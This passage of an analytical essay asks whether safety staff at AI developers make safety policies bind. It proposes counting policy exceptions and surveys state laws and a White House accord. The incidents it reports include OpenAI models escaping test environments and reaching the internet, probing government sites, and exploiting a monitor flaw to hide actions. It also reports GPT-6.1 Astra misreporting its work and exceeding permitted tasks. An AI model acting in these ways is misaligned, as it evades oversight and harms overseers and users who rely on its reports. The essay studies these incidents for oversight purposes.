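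OpenAI's steps in August differ because a written rule did apply. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, and according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted before it was certain.

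OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said that its safeguards were now sufficient. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

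These are large improvements, and the threshold seems to have helped bring them about. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. The policy delayed the release by a few weeks and restricted some features, but OpenAI still released the product. This doesn't prove that the policy was ceremonial, because the framework promised only safeguards, and a developer that adds them quickly has kept its word. Still, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Challenger explosion, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. Pressure to produce gradually shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to prove that something is unsafe, when others should have to prove that it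 is safe. The paper recommends that safety staff have the power to halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to override them. OpenAI's posts about Astra don't name the people who decided that it was ready.

### Monitoring that staff can act on

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its safety staff more authority than most of their job descriptions suggest. Automated monitors now check what models do in training and evaluation runs that involve tools. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

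This gives the people on duty some authority to decide. It also puts the burden of proof where Barkett and colleagues want it, because the run stops if nobody can settle the question in time. The decision covers only a single training run, not the release of a model, but a safety researcher who can stop a run has a power that ethics staff at technology companies almost never had.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. The company promised its Superalignment team the same share in 2023, but that promise covered a fifth of the whole company's computing power, for research, while the monitoring applies only to some runs. The monitoring may still be the more durable commitment, because it is a condition of starting a run, so its budget grows with the work and needs no separate request. The Superalignment team had to ask for its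 chips repeatedly, and each request could be refused.

The arrangement depends on how well the monitors work. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked this.

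### The September pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The news became public on September 25, a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes agents that found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere.

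The pause probably didn't begin as a response to bad publicity, though its timing made it look like one. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed work on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about September 20. If so, OpenAI stopped several days before it told anyone outside. It presumably already knew about the incidents on government websites, and may have expected them to become public.

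OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the company to decide what confidence required. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked internet access and started training again. It did not announce this until October 23.

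The repairs seem to have been real, and finding such flaws is what a pause should be for. But no published rule said when the pause had to start or end, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its own conditions. A company that pauses at its own discretion can become much less careful from one year to the next without breaking any promise.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking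 with the user. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product because of the kind of results its safety staff work on. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. The words "didn't quite" suggest a narrow failure. OpenAI refused to accept a small shortfall, unlike the managers who accepted a series of them in the years before the Challenger explosion.

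Several facts weaken the case as evidence about safety hires. The press reports don't mention a threshold in the Preparedness Framework or identify who made the decision. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgment than a rule. The executives above Jain may have accepted a recommendation from the safety team, or made the decision themselves and left Jain to explain it.

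Shelving the model may also have done little harm to OpenAI's business. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 series a week earlier and expected to release more soon. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, since a customer who asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to delete half the records and claim that everything went well. Ethics staff at other companies had the most success when safety and product quality called for the same decision, as they did here. A better test of whether safety policies bind would be a model that customers loved but that failed a safety evaluation for reasons they would never notice.

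A developer can still use a model internally without releasing it. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe too, but that the bar was extremely high for models it ships to users. It is unclear from this how much OpenAI's own staff continued to work with GPT-6.1 Astra, the kind of use Stix and colleagues had warned about.

### Accidents, laws and safety staff

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The finding about Astra partly supports this. But by OpenAI's own account, the first pause came immediately after the attack, and it is hard to believe that the company would have taken the same steps that month without it.

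The attack may also have changed what people inside the companies believed. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source said it had started a broader shift in thinking at AI developers about how to scale safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers were really concerned because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought. If that is right, the attack persuaded some of the people who build the models, and safety staff gained allies in the teams they were supposed to restrain. That would differ from what happened at Tilcsik's agency, where the opponents retired without changing their minds.

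Lawmakers were also demanding action. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for a slower pace, so carrying on as usual would have looked hypocritical. California's SB-53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to take the Critical threshold seriously, although the law's fines would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The federal government pushed the other way, and President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Because these pressures all arrived within three months, it's impossible to say how much each one mattered.

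Selective disclosure makes the problem worse. Companies announce pauses because pauses make them look responsible, but they don't announce refusing a safety researcher's request for a delay. The refusals to give the Superalignment team chips became public only because people who knew about them talked to reporters. A list of known decisions will therefore include most of the times safety staff got what they asked for and few of the times they were refused.

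Researchers could compare developers to see whether those with stronger safety teams reacted faster or more thoroughly to similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from test environments, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. However, these companies also differ in size, products and legal advice, and there are too few of them to control for these differences.

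Even where an accident was the immediate cause, safety staff may have made the response possible. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came close to the Critical level. Somebody had to define that level, build the tests and run them on Astra. Without that work, the company might have learned what the model could do only after releasing it. This influence is easy to miss because the people responsible may have left by the time it matters, as several leaders of OpenAI's safety teams had. But the tests could equally well have survived as routine, run by staff with no strong convictions about them.

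Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is the best evidence that safety hires can make a policy bind. Karnofsky mentions no accident that forced the company to act. The policy set out the safeguards in advance, the responsible scaling officer had real authority, and Karnofsky can describe how staff enforced the standard against colleagues with other priorities. The burden of meeting that standard was also acceptable to Anthropic. When the next standard looked too burdensome, Karnofsky led the effort to remove it.

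## Does the agency's story carry over to AI developers, and how could an outsider tell?

AI developers are roughly in the middle of the process Tilcsik describes. They have created specialist jobs and filled many of them with people who believe in safety policies, but several of the conditions that let the economists win are missing. The table compares the public record on AI developers with his five steps and with five conditions that helped the process.

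| Step or condition at the agency | At AI developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders adopted a policy they did not believe in | Absent at Anthropic and OpenAI, unknown at most others | Both published policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit |
| The policy created specialist work | Present | Every new model needs tests, filters and safety reports |
| The specialists believed in the policy | Present | Karnofsky, for one, had helped develop the idea |
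| They stayed, kept their views and rose | Unknown | Several safety leaders left OpenAI in 2026, but nobody has published departure rates |
| They used their posts to apply the policy | Present at Anthropic in 2025, unknown elsewhere | Staff got the required filters built |
| Opponents had to leave | Absent | Founders face no retirement age |
| The newcomers had senior allies | Present | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer was a co-founder |
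| The policy gave a definite answer | Absent | Thresholds need judgment |
| The newcomers agreed with each other | Absent | Safety researchers disagree about dangers and methods |
| There was enough time | Unknown | The agency needed ten years |

### Policies that began with believers

Unlike the Old Guard, many of the people behind the first frontier safety policies believed in them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but that the companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

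If they are right, a developer could go through the agency's story in reverse. The policy starts with people who believe in it, and then the company raises money and hires hundreds of others who came to build products. The policy could become ceremonial if the new hires treat it as somebody else's job, even if none of them opposes it. Turnover saved the agency's formula by replacing skeptics with believers, but it may weaken a policy at a company that believers founded.

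Developers that published a policy after the Seoul summit may resemble the agency more than earlier adopters do, since they had an outside demand to satisfy. Similarly, early adopters of executive pay plans were more likely than later ones to want the incentive itself. A safety hire with strong convictions might therefore add more at a late adopter, where fewer colleagues share those convictions, but would probably meet more resistance there.

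### Founders, shares and fast growth

The economists outlasted their superiors, but safety hires who disagree with an AI company's founder can't plan on doing the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was born in 1985 and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, in 1983. Even if they faced a retirement age of 65, neither would have to leave before 2048. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within days.

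A founder who believes in the policy protects it only while that belief lasts. Having a co-founder as responsible scaling officer probably helped Anthropic's staff when they were asking other departments to build filters. But the policy then depends on a few people who are hard to replace and may change their minds when it becomes expensive.

Staff at AI developers also commonly hold shares in the company, whereas the economists' salaries didn't depend on where the agency's money went. In an invented example, a safety researcher with shares worth $2 million would lose $40,000 if the company followed her recommendation to delay a release by three months and its value fell by 2 percent as a result. Shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could make them worthless. But this applies only to disasters that would hurt the company while she still owns the shares.

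Shares that employees earn over several years give them a reason to stay, which the agency's story suggests is valuable, but can also discourage them from speaking out. In 2024 Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision for canceling departing employees' shares. He said the company had never used it and should never have had it.

Fast growth creates senior posts for newcomers, but it also reduces the share of staff who remember why a rule exists. If a company doubles its staff every year, at most one employee in eight was there three years ago. That may matter little for releases, which a handful of people decide, but more for daily choices about filters and internal use.

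### Judgment in place of a formula

The agency's formula gave a definite answer, but two honest safety researchers can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. An executive who wants to release the model can then side with the researcher who thinks it hasn't.

Engineers distinguish between *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether the specification was right. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that AI developers rely too much on testing models as separate components. A model can score well on every benchmark and still do harm once people connect it to other software and use it in ways the testers did not anticipate. At the agency, verification was enough to show whether officials followed the formula. Checking whether an AI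 developer has kept to a safety threshold usually requires people to judge the test as well as the result, so staff can disagree in good faith about whether the company has followed its own rule.

Besides test results, safety researchers disagree about which risks to worry about and how to reduce them. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that hypothetical future AI is a disaster in itself, and argue that people who worry about this have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. They want developers to learn from accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Kroll's co-author Andrew Smart works at Google Research, so this disagreement exists inside the companies too. A developer that recruits from both camps could end up like BancoSol, whose bankers and social workers distrusted each other.

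Some safety work also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about training models on human preferences, which researchers first developed for safety but which also makes chatbots more helpful. Only nine were about safety evaluations, the kind of test that frontier safety policies depend on, and none was about controlling a model that its developer can't trust.

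A company could therefore employ many safety researchers while few of them worked on anything that might stop a release, so the number of safety staff is a poor guide to whether a policy constrains what the company does. The count covers only published work, though, and developers have good reasons to keep some research private, such as not helping attackers. It also ends before the companies had much reason to worry about their models escaping from tests.

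### Ten years may be too long

Frontier safety policies date from 2023, so at the agency's pace they would take full effect in 2033. The agency could make up for its delay, because a subsidiary that received too little money in 1998 could receive more in 2006. The loss of control that Christiano fears would be irreversible.

But other organizations may move faster than the agency, which had to wait for the Old Guard to retire. Anthropic had its Level 3 safeguards in place 20 months after it published its policy, although it later dropped the harder requirement to protect its models from theft by states.

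### Should people who worry about AI work for these companies?

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argued that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. He thought the company had been manipulative and reckless, and that groups worried about AI should not steer talented people toward it. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, shared much of this low opinion but replied that listing a job was not an endorsement of the employer, and that the board now listed only OpenAI's jobs in security and direct safety work.

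The first argument for joining is that somebody inside a company has to carry out any rule, whether managers or legislators wrote it. Anthropic's filters, for example, needed people inside the company to build and defend them. Barkett and colleagues, who are very critical of the developers, observe that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so outside bodies fall further behind every year. Christiano and Hubinger both chose to work from inside despite their fears. If people like them refused, the companies would presumably hire others who worried less.

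The case against is that a respected safety researcher helps a company even if she changes nothing. Delaney and colleagues expect developers with a better reputation for safety to attract the best staff and the most customers more easily. Her work may also reassure legislators. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations that perform risk management as an end in itself, and a company that does this needs capable people to make its risk management convincing. Coxon and Robinson both left and publicly criticized the industry, which at least ended any reassurance their presence had given.

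The two arguments apply to different people. A famous recruit lends a company a lot of credibility, while an engineer who makes filters cheaper to run lends it almost none and may be hard to replace. The famous recruit therefore has more reason to insist on a role with decision-making power, and to say publicly, as Christiano did, that joining is not an endorsement.

The argument that somebody worse would take the job is strong for a post that can stop a training run, because a careless person there might let a dangerous run continue, but weak for a post that mainly produces public documents. If the policy behind those documents is ceremonial, a less able writer would produce a less convincing report, and outsiders might notice the problem sooner.

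Both sides also have to guess how often safety staff's objections change decisions. If they usually do, the company deserves the credibility those staff bring. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. Such a record would protect the people who object and provide evidence about whether joining the company had been worthwhile.

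### Counting exceptions

The most useful number in Tilcsik's study is the share of money that the agency gave out without using the formula. It fell from nearly 40 percent to under 3 percent, so anyone could see that practice had changed without knowing what officials believed. AI developers could publish a similar figure: the percentage of decisions covered by their safety policy in which they made an exception to it.

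A covered decision is one for which the policy sets a definite requirement, such as finishing a test before release. The company makes an exception when it goes ahead without meeting that requirement, even if a senior person signs a waiver. If *e* is the share of covered decisions that it makes by exception, and *c* is the share of all important decisions that the policy covers, then the share it makes outside the policy is:

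1 − *c*(1 − *e*)

This last figure is the most comparable to the agency's, because it also counts decisions on which the policy has no definite requirement. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 50 important decisions about its models in a year, and its policy covers 40 of them.

| Decision | Total | Covered by the policy | Made by exception | Exception rate | Share outside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
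| Releasing a model to the public | 6 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 17% |
| Letting staff use a new model | 14 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 64% |
| Changing a safeguard | 30 | 24 | 2 | 8% | 27% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 36% |

The exception rate is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. The policy covers 80 percent of the decisions, so the share made outside it, counting exceptions, is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. That is close to the agency's figure in the years when it worked around its formula. The breakdown shows that the trouble is mainly in internal use, which an outsider who watched only the releases would miss.

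A company could improve its rate without changing its conduct. If this company split 20 of its approved safeguard changes into 60 smaller ones, its 8 exceptions would be spread over 80 covered decisions, and the rate would fall to 10 percent. The agency's figure was harder to manipulate because it measured money. A developer could weight its decisions by the computing power or the number of customers they affect. If the one model released by exception accounted for 70 percent of all customer use, the exception rate for releases, weighted by use, would be about 70 percent instead of 17.

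A company can also hide an exception by revising its policy. Suppose a policy requires filters to block 95 percent of attacks, a new model's filters block 92 percent, and the company lowers the requirement to 90 percent a week before launch. The records would then show no exception. An auditor could catch this by judging each decision against the version of the policy in force when testing of that model began.

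Vague wording would have a similar effect. A policy under which the company "may consider" a pause can never produce an exception, so a company with a rate of zero could be very careful or could have promised nothing. This is why *c* matters as much as *e*. Someone other than the developer would have to judge which commitments are definite enough to count.

An exception can also make a company more cautious than its policy requires. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently without a written threshold that required it to. A count of exceptions should list such decisions separately, because a company that often stops when its policy would allow it to continue has a weak policy and, for now, careful managers.

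Some exceptions in the other direction are reasonable too. A team that finds a serious security flaw may be right to install a fix before finishing every test. If each exception led to a fine or a scandal, staff would stop recording them. Barkett and colleagues suggest that developers borrow from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in American aviation report problems anonymously and without blame. A developer could similarly publish its exceptions with reasons and face a penalty only for leaving one out.

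### What else to count

Three other counts would help outsiders interpret the exception rate:

- **Tenure in decision posts.** How long have the people who can approve or block a model held that power, and what did they do before? Press reports already supply part of this for OpenAI.
- **Recorded refusals.** How often did safety staff advise against a training run, a release or a change to a safeguard, and how often did the company go ahead anyway?
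- **Missed tests.** Which tests that the policy required were unfinished when the company made its decision? How many days before launch did the results of the others arrive?

None of these numbers means much alone. A year without refusals may mean that the models were safe, or that staff had stopped raising objections they didn't expect to win, as some ethics staff at technology companies did. Long tenure with no refusals and a rising exception rate would suggest that the specialists had adopted the company's outlook. Frequent refusals, frequent overrides and short tenure would suggest that they had kept their standards and left.

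### What the laws and the accord make public

Several American states and the EU now require developers to disclose some of this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the rules in California, New York and the EU generally make developers assess and report on their risks, while Illinois also requires a check by a third party. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors.

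| Source | Dates | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published policies, reports on new models, incident reports to the state | No independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Similar duties in New York | No independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure to the state and whistleblower rules from January 1, 2027; policy and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Yearly independent audits, with published results | The state may keep some information confidential |
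| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the EU gained enforcement powers over the underlying duties in August 2026 | Policies and model reports for the EU's AI Office | The public sees summaries at most |
| White House accord | Auditor and internal team by December 31, 2026; control standards and first board committee meeting by January 31, 2027 | Four layers of control inside each company | Voluntary, with no duty to publish |

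The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). For Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists which duties begin each year and argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* goes further and argues that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

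Illinois's audits are the most promising source for an exception rate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill provides for publishing audit results but exempts specified information from the state's freedom-of-information law. The bill also rules out private lawsuits, so an outsider who suspects a violation has to persuade the attorney general to act.

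These audits check compliance with a policy, so they can't show whether the policy requires enough, and the developer hires the auditor. Barkett and colleagues point to Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. They would prefer evaluators who are funded by someone other than the developer and who publish their findings in full, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

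Illinois's law also covers internal use, where the invented developer made most of its exceptions. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The summaries and incident reports both go to the state's emergency management agency, and the incident reports also go to the attorney general. It is unclear how much of either the public will see.

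Staff may be a better source. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns. With these protections, an employee who knows that a test finished after the launch could report it with less fear.

The White House accord creates jobs more directly than it creates information. Six companies signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that it fits on one page. Its four layers are controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The agency hired its economists to satisfy a similar outside demand,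 so the internal teams could matter more than the companies expect if the companies hire people with strong views about how to do the work.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later. They say only that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify one testing method, so two companies could pass audits that checked very different things. The terms listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) include no duty to publish anything, and there is no formal enforcement.

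Other federal information is not yet available to outsiders. A June 2 presidential order set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release, but its framework was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives, which might reveal overrides that no company would disclose voluntarily.

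Outsiders can already estimate *c* by reading the published policies and judging which commitments are definite. They can sometimes spot a missed test if a company dates its results. They probably can't estimate *e* until Illinois's first audits, and then only if the auditors count exceptions and publish the number. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, so they could adopt one definition of an exception much sooner.

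Refusals will be the hardest to count. An auditor checking whether the company followed its policy has no obvious reason to ask how often safety staff objected to something the policy allowed. Unless developers record those objections, even a thorough audit could miss staff who tried and failed to make the policy stricter.
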